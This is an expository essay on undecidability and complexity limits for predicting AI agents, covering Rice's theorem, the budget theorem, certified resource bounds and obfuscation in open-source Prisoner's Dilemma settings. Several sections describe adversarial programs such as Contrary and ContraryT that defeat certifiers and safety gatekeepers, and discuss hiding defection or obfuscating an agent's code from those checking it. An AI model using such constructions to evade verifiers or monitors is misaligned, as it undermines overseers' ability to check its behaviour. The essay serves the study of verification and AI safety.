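# Certified resource bounds and the prediction of other AI agents

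## Why can an arbitrary agent not be predicted from its code?

A certified resource bound is a machine-checkable proof, attached to a program, that the program will finish within a stated number of steps or stay within a stated amount of memory. Such proofs might help one AI agent predict another. In this literature, an agent is a program that receives information about a situation, often including another agent's code, and outputs an action. Software agents can read each other's code in full. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) notes that human institutions are partly in the same position, since one company can read another's bylaws.

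Someone who has an agent's code may still be unable to predict what the agent will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and nearly every other question about a program's behaviour is just as hard. The proofs are short, and they show which assumption about an agent would have to be dropped for it to become predictable.

### Two agents and one game

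The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, given for the player who picks the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | -1 |
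| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting. Two players who reason this way score 0 each, although they would have scored 2 each by cooperating.

When programs play the game, each owner submits an agent, which receives the other agent's source code as input and outputs one move. Critch and colleagues write the outcome in Python as the pair `agent1(agent2.source)`, `agent2(agent1.source)`. The simplest agents ignore their input. CooperateBot always outputs C, and DefectBot always outputs D. A more interesting agent would cooperate with opponents that cooperate with it and defect against the rest. Defecting against such an agent is no longer the better choice, because it would defect in response. To play this way, an agent has to find out its opponent's move before making its own.

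An agent could try to predict an opponent by running its code, analysing the code without running it, or checking a proof about the code that somebody else, perhaps the opponent's owner, has supplied.

Running the code looks easiest:

```
def A(opp_source):
    if run(opp_source, A.source) == C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Against CooperateBot this agent sees C and cooperates, and against DefectBot it sees D and defects. Suppose the opponent B is a copy of A. To choose a move, A runs B on A's source. That run starts by running A on B's source, which starts by running B again, and so on without end. Every call waits for the call inside it, so neither agent ever moves.

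Two agents that each run the other to the end cannot both stop. If they did, A would take more steps than B, because A runs all of B and then does a little more. By the same reasoning, B would take more steps than A, which is a contradiction. Faster hardware or cleverer code around the simulation does not help.

Duclaux and colleagues give this regress as their reason for concentrating on agents that search for proofs. They also assume that every program in the game halts when it runs on any other or on itself. This is a large assumption, because it excludes A, which never halts on its own source, and there is no general way to check it from the code.

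### The halting problem

The least that an analysis of the opponent should establish is whether the opponent will output anything at all. Suppose somebody offers a function `halts(p, x)` that always stops and correctly reports whether program `p` stops on input `x`. With it anyone can write this program:

```
def G(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

Suppose we run G on its own code. If `halts` reports that G stops on that input, G loops forever, so `halts` was wrong. If `halts` reports that G does not stop, G immediately returns 0, so `halts` was wrong again. The rest of G is ordinary code, so the function `halts` cannot exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) bases a series of results about gatekeepers for AI-written code on this one argument.

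For each proposed `halts`, the proof produces a program G on which that proposal fails. G is easy to understand once one knows what `halts` does, so the proof does not produce a program that nobody can understand.

### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost every question about what a program computes. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on which output a program gives on each input and on which inputs it gives none, so two programs that compute the same thing either both have the property or both lack it. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and some do not. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it (Rice's theorem).

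The proof is a reduction, which turns a supposed solution of the new problem into a solution of the halting problem. Take any non-trivial semantic property P, and let Loop be a program that runs forever on every input. Assume for the moment that Loop lacks P. Some program has P, since P is non-trivial; call it g. Now take any program M and input w, and write down:

```
def q(x):
    run M on w      # ignore the result
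    return g(x)
```

If M halts on w, q then does exactly what g does, so q has P. If M never halts on w, q never outputs anything, like Loop, so q lacks P. An algorithm that decided P could therefore determine from the text of q whether M halts on w. No algorithm can do that for every M and w, so no algorithm decides P. If Loop has P, the same argument works with a g that lacks P and the answers reversed.

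In the game, the property of interest is "cooperates with me", that is, "outputs C when given my source code". This property is semantic, and it is non-trivial because CooperateBot has it and DefectBot lacks it. If g is CooperateBot, q is an agent that first runs M on w and then cooperates. A predictor that could always determine from the code whether such an agent cooperates could solve the halting problem. This is true even though the predictor has the opponent's complete source code and no time limit.

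*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) replaces "return C" in the agent above with a harmful act. Its program HaltHarm runs a given machine on a given input and then harms humans, so it does harm if and only if the machine halts. Since no algorithm can decide halting in general, none can decide in general whether a program is harmful, which is an instance of Rice's theorem. Applying this result to superintelligence requires the further assumption that such a system must be able to simulate any program and takes in data as complex as the state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss restricted classes of programs on the ground that problems such as epidemics and climate change call for unrestricted ones, but they assert this more than they argue for it. An operator who may refuse programs has an easier task than one who must classify every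 program, and the theorem does not show that the operator would have to refuse the useful ones.

### Programs that contain their own code

The agent A above used `A.source`, its own text. It may seem that a program cannot contain a full copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. The way round this is to store most of the text once, as data, and use it twice. Two lines of Python do it:

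```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it. The second fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is the same two lines. Programmers call such a program a quine. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes this by showing that, for any program with a slot for a piece of code, there is a program that behaves as if its own code stood in the slot. In practice nobody needs this trick to give a program its own code. Critch and colleagues attach a copy of the source to each agent, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a running program can copy its own code from memory.

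An agent can use self-reference to defeat a predictor. Let `predict` be any function that takes an agent's code and input, always stops, and outputs a prediction of the agent's move.

```
def Contrary(opp_source):
    if predict(Contrary.source, opp_source) == C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Contrary always outputs a move, and `predict` is always wrong about it. `predict` can avoid this error only by running forever on some programs. For example, a predictor that runs Contrary is never wrong about it, because neither program finishes. Melo and colleagues use the same construction as Contrary against a verifier that is supposed to certify AI systems as aligned.

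Pérez-Acle built and ran a relative of Contrary that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. A certifier that never approves an unsafe program can therefore never approve this one, so the program never performs the operation and is safe but uncertified. Pérez-Acle built such an adversary for each of four simple certifiers. One certifier approves any code that lacks the forbidden instruction, and another approves any program that halts within 1,000 steps without using it. None of the four certified its own adversary, and no adversary performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and turning one into its adversary added fewer than 1,000 characters. So hard cases are short, and anyone who has the predictor's code can produce one mechanically, including an opponent in a game where agents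 read each other's source.

### What a finite record can confirm

If a program halts, running it will eventually show that, but no amount of running it can prove that it will never halt. A set of programs is *computably enumerable*, or in Pérez-Acle's plainer term *confirmable*, if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The halting programs are confirmable, but the non-halting ones are not, because if they were, one could decide the halting problem by alternating between the two confirming procedures until one accepted.

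This limits what certificates can do. A certificate is finite evidence that a program has a property, which a checker that always stops can verify. Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can exist for every program with a property, and for no others, exactly when the property is confirmable. If the property is confirmable, the certificate can be a number of steps, and the checker runs the confirming procedure for that many steps. If such certificates exist, a confirming procedure can try every possible certificate in order until one passes.

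In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can confirm that its opponent cooperates with it by running the opponent until it outputs C. The number of steps this takes is the certificate. It can confirm defection in the same way. No certificate scheme can cover every opponent that never outputs a move, and all the undecidability in the one-round game comes from this case. If the agents are certain to stop, running the opponent always reveals its move eventually.

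Claims about behaviour on every input are harder. Pérez-Acle compares three rules that a gatekeeper might impose on submitted programs:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret bit | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

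A record of the forbidden operation proves that the program performed it, whatever the program does later, but a clean record of any length leaves open what the next step will do. A finite record cannot settle secrecy either way, because two outputs that agree so far may still diverge, and an output that seems to have fallen short may only be slow. Nor can it settle whether every request gets an answer, because it covers only finitely many requests, and an unanswered one looks the same whether the answer is late or will never come.

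The last row of the table applies to the rule "stops on every input", so every trustworthy scheme for certifying this rule will leave out some programs that do always stop. It will leave out infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, adding them by hand would make the full set confirmable, which it is not.

Pérez-Acle's best illustration is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, and nobody has proved the conjecture. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, because tests that short could not reach a counterexample. A control program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. An agent that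 cooperates for as long as Goldbach's conjecture holds up would be short and readable, but its opponents would have to settle the conjecture to know whether it would ever stop cooperating.

### What the theorem does not cover

Undecidability applies to families of programs. For one program on one input, the answer is yes or no, and it is often obvious. It is easy to see, for example, that CooperateBot cooperates. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that many individual programs are predictable despite the halting problem.

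A bigger gap is that Rice's theorem may not apply to a restricted class of programs. Its proof needs the program q, which runs an arbitrary program M for as long as M takes, so the proof doesn't apply to a class that excludes q. Papers sometimes overlook this. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines the admissible agents as those that keep within a budget of computation, memory, time, data and tool calls, then cites Rice's theorem to conclude that no procedure can certify which of them are generally intelligent. But the theorem is about all programs, and an agent that first runs M without limit breaks the budget. The conclusion might still be true, since the paper's definition of general intelligence can range over unlimited tasks, but it needs a different proof.

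The theorem also does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under a thousand characters long or contains a certain instruction, which one can check by reading the code. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 agent, which Duclaux and colleagues discuss under the name CliqueBot, cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own, so it needs only to compare two strings, without any prediction. Its weakness is that changing a variable name in one program ends cooperation. A strict test of the text can guarantee something about behaviour. A program that lacks a forbidden instruction, and has no means of generating it, will not perform it. But this test rejects many harmless programs, such as those in which the instruction sits in a branch that never runs.

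Pérez-Acle tested approximate prediction by generating 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and measuring how often a short trial run misses a violation. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step trial missed 30.2%, a 16-step trial missed 2.9% and a 32-step trial missed 0.2%. Across the entire sample, a 64-step trial missed two programs and a 128-step trial missed none. Random programs that commit a violation therefore tend to do so early.

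How reassuring this is depends on where the opponent's code comes from. The programs in the sample were random strings of instructions. An opponent in a game comes from an owner who may gain by hiding a defection behind a long computation, and Contrary shows how little effort that takes. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the containment article, notes that people run unproved software on their smartphones every day without disaster, but that it is not obvious the same confidence would carry over to a superintelligent system. In the published version, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best one can hope for is an error rate that is small but never zero, which is right for arbitrary programs but does not hold for every restricted class.

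### Bounded, enforced and certified

One simple proposal is for agents to deal only with a restricted class of agents, those with a certified resource bound. Each agent would come with a proof that it stops within a given number of steps, or that it looks only a given number of moves ahead when it chooses. The other agent would check this proof before making its prediction. A limit on moves does not limit the number of steps, since an agent that looks only two moves ahead might still compute for a year over each move.

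Discussions of such limits often run together three situations that leave an opponent with very different knowledge.

An agent may have a resource bound that nobody can yet prove. For example, an agent might start with the length of its opponent's code, then repeatedly halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. It cooperates once the number reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture, which is unproven, implies that this process always ends. If the conjecture is true, the agent has a bound for every input size, but nobody today can give an opponent a proof of it.

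The system that runs a program may also enforce a bound from outside. The Ethereum blockchain charges every transaction for its computation and stops it when its budget runs out. Nothing guarantees that a language model will generate the end marker that finishes its text, so the surrounding software stops it after a fixed number of steps, as Melo and colleagues describe. Such a timeout makes the combined system finite, but the timer is not in the code that the opponent read. To predict the agent, the opponent must also know that the timer exists, how long it runs and which move counts as played when it goes off, and must trust whoever operates the timer.

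With a certified bound, the code comes with evidence that the recipient can check before running anything. Pérez-Acle lists two working examples of related ideas. One is the verifier for Linux kernel extensions, which rejects every program it cannot prove safe, and the other is proof-carrying code, in which the supplier delivers the proof along with the program. An enforced limit can sometimes be turned into a certified one with little extra work. If the step counter is part of the agent's own code and the agent cannot bypass it, a short proof about the counter covers all the code that runs under it.

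### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues make the most direct case for requiring AI systems to halt. They call a system aligned if a judge function, which takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false, returns true for every input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide this for arbitrary systems. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proved properties, including a guarantee that the system always halts, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems after the fact. They argue that alignment and other properties become decidable once halting is guaranteed.

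The worked example is a feed-forward neural network, which performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. If inputs are L bits long, the judge can in principle check all 2^L of them. This can fail when an agent has loops, because an agent that keeps calling a language model until some output appears may never stop, even though each call does. The proposed fix is a global step counter, or a parameter inside the model that moves it into a final state after a set number of rounds.

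Halting alone does not make an agent behave well. DefectBot, for example, halts after one step and always defects. Melo and colleagues accept this and add that the techniques that guarantee good outputs from a halting system could equally guarantee bad ones.

The claim about decidability has a narrower basis than their wording suggests, because it depends on inputs of fixed length. A small change to one of Pérez-Acle's constructions shows what happens without that condition. Let n be the length of the opponent's code:

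```
def S(n):
    run M on w for n steps
    if M has halted:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

S always stops after roughly n steps, and a certificate of this would be easy to write. Yet S cooperates with opponents of every length if and only if M never halts on w, which no algorithm can decide in general. A certificate of halting therefore makes each output computable, but whether an agent cooperates with everyone remains undecidable in general.

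Fixing the input length restores decidability, but there can be too many inputs to check. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^800 possible values, or about 10^241. Melo and colleagues call exhaustive checking intractable and suggest dividing the network's input space into regions instead, which may help for some networks. Elsewhere they give 2^80 as an example of a tractable scale. At a billion steps a second, 2^80 steps would take one machine about 38 million years and a million machines about 38 years.

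Their more practical suggestion is to run the judge alongside the system and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees approved outputs, provided the judge always stops. The guarantee comes from the filter, and the system has to halt only so that the filter has an output to examine. Similarly, if an agent is in a wrapper that turns every D into C, an opponent who knows the agent stops can predict its move by reading only the wrapper.

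Melo and colleagues are less convincing when they propose giving the system a utility function, reward minus a penalty that grows with running time, so that continuing eventually becomes a losing choice. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, and it would be one for a system that maximises the function perfectly and can always choose to stop. But whether a given program maximises it is a semantic property, and they have just shown that no verifier can decide such properties for arbitrary systems. The penalty gives the system an incentive to stop, but it doesn't enforce or certify a bound on running time.

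In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent needs to know the other agent's output on only one input, the opponent's own source code. It does not need to approve the agent's behavior on every input. If the agent carries a certificate that it stops within T steps, the opponent can run it on that input and read off the move, provided the opponent can run for T steps and does not have to finish sooner itself.

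## What does it cost to predict an agent that is guaranteed to stop?

Running an agent that is certified to stop within a budget of T steps always reveals its move. The remaining questions are how much computation this takes and whether a predictor that reads the agent's code can use less.

### Running an agent to the end of its budget

Pérez-Acle rewrites the three gatekeeper rules so that each covers only a program's first T steps. All three then become decidable, simply by running the program:

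| Rule, limited to T steps | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | 1 |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret bit | 2, one for each value of the bit |
| Answer each of N requests | N |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it takes one run to find out whether an agent defects against a particular opponent, and N runs to find out whether it cooperates with each of N opponents. Some questions about running time are just as easy. Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. Rice's theorem does not cover such questions, because they are not about what the program computes.

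The time limit changes the rule, however. A program that defects at step T + 1 obeys the limited rule but breaks the original one. If a certificate proves that an agent stops within T steps, the agent cannot defect later, so the answer for the limited rule also holds for the original one.

Predicting an agent with a budget of T steps by running it takes up to about cT steps, where c is the number of steps the predictor needs to run one step of the agent. Usually c is greater than 1, because the predictor has to fetch each instruction, work out what it does and update a record of the agent's memory. A simple interpreter can easily have a c of 10 or more, but c can be close to 1 if the processor executes the agent's code directly, with a step counter attached.

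### The budget theorem

Reading a program is sometimes much faster than running it. One of Pérez-Acle's test programs counts down from a number d and then performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. If d is a billion, a trial run takes about two billion steps, but anyone who understands the loop can work out the answer at once.

Pérez-Acle's budget theorem, from November 2026, rules out a predictor that is this quick on every program. Let `predict` be any function that always stops and correctly reports whether a given agent defects against a given opponent within T steps. (The original theorem is about a forbidden operation, and defection plays that part here.) The proof gives the earlier agent Contrary a budget:

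```
def ContraryT(opp_source):
    if predict(ContraryT.source, opp_source, T) == "defects":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Suppose `predict` takes t steps on this program. ContraryT spends about ct steps running `predict` and then a few more, say c₀, to output its move. If the total is at most T, then `predict` is wrong whatever it outputs. If it outputs "defects", ContraryT cooperates. If it outputs "does not defect", ContraryT defects, and does so within the T steps. A predictor that is always right must therefore have ct + c₀ > T, which means that

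t > (T − c₀) / c.

`predict` can be right about this program only if it outputs "does not defect within T steps" and takes so long to do so that ContraryT has no time left to defect.

Pérez-Acle's own inequality is slightly more general: c·g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀, where ℓ is the length of the predictor's input and g converts the predictor's steps into steps of the program that runs it. On a machine that can reach any memory cell in one step, g can be linear, which gives the simple form above, apart from the small term ℓ. The proof assumes only that programs can run other programs without much overhead and can refer to their own code, both of which are true on ordinary computers.

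The program is also short. It consists of the predictor's code, a fixed wrapper and the number T in binary, and only T gets longer as the budget grows. A budget of 10^12 steps takes 40 bits to write, so with about 40 bits added to the fixed text, the predictor must run for on the order of 10^12/c steps. No predictor that is always right can run in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in T.

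Using secret coin tosses does not let the predictor do better than chance. Suppose it outputs "defects" with probability p, and ContraryT runs it with independent tosses. The prediction is then right with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half.

Requiring a certificate doesn't exclude such programs either. If `predict` has a certified bound of t steps, we can easily prove that ContraryT stops within about ct + c₀ steps, since it makes one call to `predict` and one comparison. So for each fast predictor, there is a certified agent that it predicts incorrectly.

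Pérez-Acle ran the construction against eight checkers, with eight budgets T from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one checker that simulated the program for its whole budget took T + 1 steps and was right about its adversary at every budget. It was also right about 40 harmless test cases. The other seven were wrong about their own adversaries every time. One of them simulated the program for half the budget and finished after T/2 + 1 steps, and its adversary, which ran the checker first, performed the forbidden operation only two steps later, at step T/2 + 3.

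The full-budget checker was right because its adversary was still running the checker at step T. If nothing stopped the adversary then, it would perform the forbidden operation after the budget had run out, so it could not have been certified to stop within T steps.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The argument is related to the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Under this theorem, programs with more time can solve problems that programs with much less time cannot. The proof describes a program that takes another program p as input, runs p on p's own code for T steps, and outputs the opposite of p's output. No program that always finishes well within T steps can compute the same function, because when run on its own code it would have to output the opposite of its own output.

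The hierarchy theorem gives a single slow program that disagrees with every fast one, whereas the budget theorem gives each fast predictor its own adversary, which some other predictor may predict easily, for example by recognising its text. Neither theorem depends on an unproved conjecture, unlike most results about how much time a problem takes, which assume something like P ≠ NP.

A predictor that lacks the resources to run an agent could rely on a helper that runs it and provides a short proof of what it did. Nobody knows whether such a proof always exists. Pérez-Acle points out that the question "does this program break the rule within T steps?", with T in binary, is complete for exponential time, meaning that every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it. If both answers always had short certificates that a checker could verify quickly, all those problems would lie in NP,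 the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates, and whether they do is also an open question.

### Finite memory and sandboxes

Every real computer has finite memory, which in principle removes undecidability. A program with m bits of memory, including its position in the code, can be in at most 2^m different states. Once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats itself forever, so if it has not performed the forbidden operation after 2^m steps, it never will.

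This is of little use in practice, because the budget theorem applies with T = 2^m. For every checker that is always right, there is some program of about m bits that the checker takes on the order of 2^m steps to check. Even with m = 100, which is less memory than a typical sentence takes up, that is about 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

The checker needs memory as well as time. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must use more than about m bits, minus an amount that depends on the length of its code. If it used fewer, an adversary that contained the checker would fit into m bits, and the checker would be wrong about it. So no agent can perfectly predict all agents with the same amount of memory as itself, give or take that small amount.

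Pérez-Acle also compares checking a program by reading it beforehand with running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation. Running the sandbox takes about T steps. A pre-check that is always right takes at least a constant fraction of T steps in the worst case, so a pre-check that is faster than that on every program must sometimes be wrong or abstain.

A gatekeeper can safely abstain from predicting, since it can refuse any program it is unsure about. Abstaining works less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents each defect whenever they cannot predict the opponent. If each is too complicated for the other's pre-check, both defect, even when both would have cooperated had they been able to predict each other.

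### Two agents with budgets

Suppose agents A and B have certified budgets T_A and T_B, and each wants to be sure of predicting the other by running it to the end. A needs at least c × T_B steps, and B needs at least c × T_A. Together these give

T_A ≥ c × T_B ≥ c² × T_A,

which is impossible if c is greater than 1. For example, let c be 10 and let B have a budget of one million steps. A then needs ten million. To predict this larger A, B needs 100 million, which raises A's requirement to a billion, and so on. If both have a budget of one million, each can follow only the first 100,000 steps of the other.

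A budget is only an upper limit, so A may finish running the other agent in fewer steps. An agent with a certificate for a million steps may output its move after ten. But two agents cannot both run each other to the end, so at least one has to choose its move before its simulation of the other finishes.

Unequal budgets allow prediction in one direction. With c = 10, an agent with slightly more than ten million steps can predict every agent certified for one million. If agents were arranged on a ladder with budgets of 10^3, 10^4, 10^5 steps and so on, each could predict all those on lower rungs (allowing a few steps for choosing a move). Each rung requires ten times the budget of the one below, and agents on the same rung still cannot predict each other in this way.

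The smaller agent may be able to predict the larger one without running it. Suppose A consists of two lines of code that run B and copy its move. B does not have the resources to run A, but it may be able to recognise what A does by reading the code, which takes almost no computation. If it does, it can predict that A will copy its move, so B will score 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. B therefore cooperates, and so does A.

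This is consistent with the budget theorem, which guarantees only that each fast predictor is wrong about some program. Two particular agents may still be able to predict each other with little computation, and agents that search for proofs about each other rely on that possibility.

### Random programs and long delays

The programs that defeat predictors here are deliberate constructions. In Pérez-Acle's sample of 2.2 million random programs, the median violator acted between step 2 and step 6, depending on program length. 99% of violators had acted by step 3 among programs of 4 instructions, and by step 21 among programs of 24. The slowest violator acted at step 123. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small version of the language, and every violator had acted by step 6.

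However, no fixed trial length works for programs of every size. The 8-step trial missed none of the violators among the shortest random programs but nearly a third among the longest. An owner can also deliberately delay a violation with the countdown program, where each extra bit in d roughly doubles the delay.

Longer trials also did not remove one kind of error. To test whether a program's published output depends on a secret bit, Pérez-Acle ran it with both values of the bit and compared the outputs after a fixed number of steps. However long the trial, the test rejected a small share of harmless programs, up to 0.37% for the longest ones. At 1,024 steps it wrongly rejected 5,433 programs. Each published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one output was always ahead of the other. The test made no errors on the 305,340 harmless programs that stopped in both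 runs before the trial ended. This favours certificates, because a predictor that knows when both runs must end can wait and compare the finished outputs.

### Does reading code beat running it?

ContraryT defeats quick predictions about a single run. Questions about many inputs raise a different problem, since each run may be short while the number of runs is enormous. Complexity theorists study this with Boolean circuits, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn n input bits into an output. A circuit has no loops, so anyone can tell how long it takes to evaluate by counting its gates, without a separate certificate.

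Suppose a circuit with n input bits outputs 1 when it defects. It is easy to find out whether it defects on one given input by evaluating it. Deciding whether it defects on any of its 2^n inputs is the circuit satisfiability problem (Circuit-SAT). Someone who can only run the circuit may have to try nearly all the inputs, because a circuit that defects on a single input looks like one that never defects until they try that input. It is not known how much reading the circuit's code helps.

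In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) conjectured that reading a circuit's code helps very little in predicting its behaviour, compared with just running it. They called this a "scaled-down Rice's theorem". Rice's theorem does not carry over to circuits word for word, because "outputs 0 when every input bit is 0" is a non-trivial semantic property that one run can decide. Barak and colleagues therefore call a property trivial if an efficient algorithm can decide it by running the circuit on inputs of its choice, knowing only the circuit's size. (An efficient algorithm runs in polynomial time and may toss coins and have a small chance of error.) The conjecture is that any semantic property of circuits that an efficient algorithm can decide from the code is trivial. Later papers call this the Black-Box Hypothesis.

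The hypothesis implies that P ≠ NP, so proving it would settle the most famous open problem in computer science. Circuit-SAT can't be solved efficiently just by running the circuit, so under the hypothesis it can't be solved efficiently from the code either, as it could be if P = NP.

### Programs that reveal more in code than in use

The same article contains the best evidence on the other side. Its main subject is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but its code reveals nothing that one could not learn by running it. Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. The simplest version of their proof uses two programs that share two secret strings, `a` and `b`, of k bits each:

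```
def Lock(x):
    return b if x == a else 0

def Tester(program):
    return 1 if program(a) == b else 0
```

Someone who can only run these programs will see only zeros. Getting anything else out of Lock would require guessing `a`, which has about 3 × 10^38 possible values when k = 128. Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can give Lock's code to Tester and get 1. Given a program that always outputs 0 instead, Tester would almost certainly return 0. The code therefore reveals a fact that just running the programs does not. Tester is much like an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since it receives another program's code, runs it on one input and accepts or rejects it.

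An extra input bit that selects between Lock and Tester combines the two into one program. Circuits are harder to handle because a circuit's input has a fixed length and may be too short to hold the circuit's own code. Barak and colleagues solve this with encryption, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Someone who can read any circuit that computes the same function as one of the resulting circuits can reconstruct the original code in time roughly quadratic in the running time. Someone who only runs the circuit cannot guess even one particular bit of information about that code better than chance.

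If one-way functions exist, these circuits refute a variant of the Black-Box Hypothesis in which the algorithm only has to be correct for circuits in a specified collection. They do not refute the original hypothesis, which concerns algorithms that decide a property correctly for every circuit.

An owner might still want to obfuscate an agent to keep opponents from predicting it. In a single round, this does not stop an opponent with enough compute to run the obfuscated agent, because that agent must output the same move as the original, and Barak and colleagues' definition of obfuscation allows at most a polynomial slowdown. Obfuscation could hide how the agent would treat others, but one run does not reveal that anyway.

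How much it helps to read a program's code depends on the language it is written in. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts that test each input bit at most once along any path. Such a program outputs 1 on some input exactly when a path leads from the start to an end marked 1. Someone who reads the program can find such a path quickly by following the arrows, while someone who can only run it may need about 2^n runs for n input bits. The Black-Box Hypothesis is therefore false for this language, and the proof needs no unproved assumptions. A designer who wants predictable agents can thus gain more from a restricted language than from a time limit alone.

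Readers at the other extreme are too weak to learn anything. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, proved the hypothesis for readers that are themselves circuits of small constant depth. Their proof takes a function f that such readers cannot compute and builds, for each input y, a circuit that computes f(y) and then behaves in one of two ways depending on the result. A reader that could tell from the code which way the circuit behaves would have computed f(y). The construction resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, with a hard function in place of the halting problem. Chapman and Williams describe the hypothesis for efficient readers in general as a major open problem.

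### If the Black-Box Hypothesis is false

Impagliazzo and colleagues asked what would follow from a counterexample. They consider a property that an efficient algorithm can decide from the code and that is highly sensitive at some function f with a fairly small circuit. Sensitive means that changing f's output on a single input changes whether the property holds, and highly sensitive means that this is so for exponentially many different inputs. They show how to use such a property to find out whether any given circuit K ever outputs 1:

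1. A known randomized method turns K into a short list of circuits. If K never outputs 1, neither do they. If K does, then with probability at least one half some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input.
2. A random shift moves that input to a random place.
3. Each circuit on the list is combined with the circuit for f, so that f's output flips wherever the listed circuit outputs 1.
4. The efficient algorithm decides the property for f and for each combination.

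If K never outputs 1, every combination still computes f, so the answers agree. If a single flip lands on a sensitive input, the answers differ, which proves that K outputs 1 somewhere. One attempt may have only a small chance of success, so Impagliazzo and colleagues raise that chance with a known amplification method.

The result is a family of circuits of size 2^o(n) that solves Circuit-SAT for circuits with n inputs and up to 2^o(n) gates. Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Exhaustive search has exponent n, so this would be a very large improvement.

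The conclusion is stronger for properties that depend only on how many inputs lead to output 1. If an efficient algorithm could decide from the code whether an agent defects on at least half of its possible inputs, polynomial-size circuits could solve Circuit-SAT. Sampling gives a good estimate of the share of inputs on which the agent defects, but it cannot distinguish exactly half from one input fewer.

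Impagliazzo and colleagues took their results as evidence that the hypothesis is hard to disprove, partly because a counterexample of this kind would refute a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most researchers then believed.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) states their Exponential Time Hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) time.

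The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that solves 3-SAT and counts the satisfying assignments in 2^o(n) time. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026 without human input, and the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler one.

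The saving is modest. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives a running time of 2^O(n/√log n) when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, n. With a million variables, and ignoring constant factors, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 224,000. P versus NP remains open. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* proposes returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, that satisfiability for formulas of length L cannot be solved in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time for any ε > 0. Dividing the exponent by √log n is too small a saving to refute that conjecture.

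The budget theorem still holds because it assumes nothing about 3-SAT. The indirect case for the Black-Box Hypothesis is now weaker. A strong counterexample once seemed unlikely partly because it would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis for circuit families. The circuit version is now refuted too, since an algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) time can be turned into circuits of about that size.

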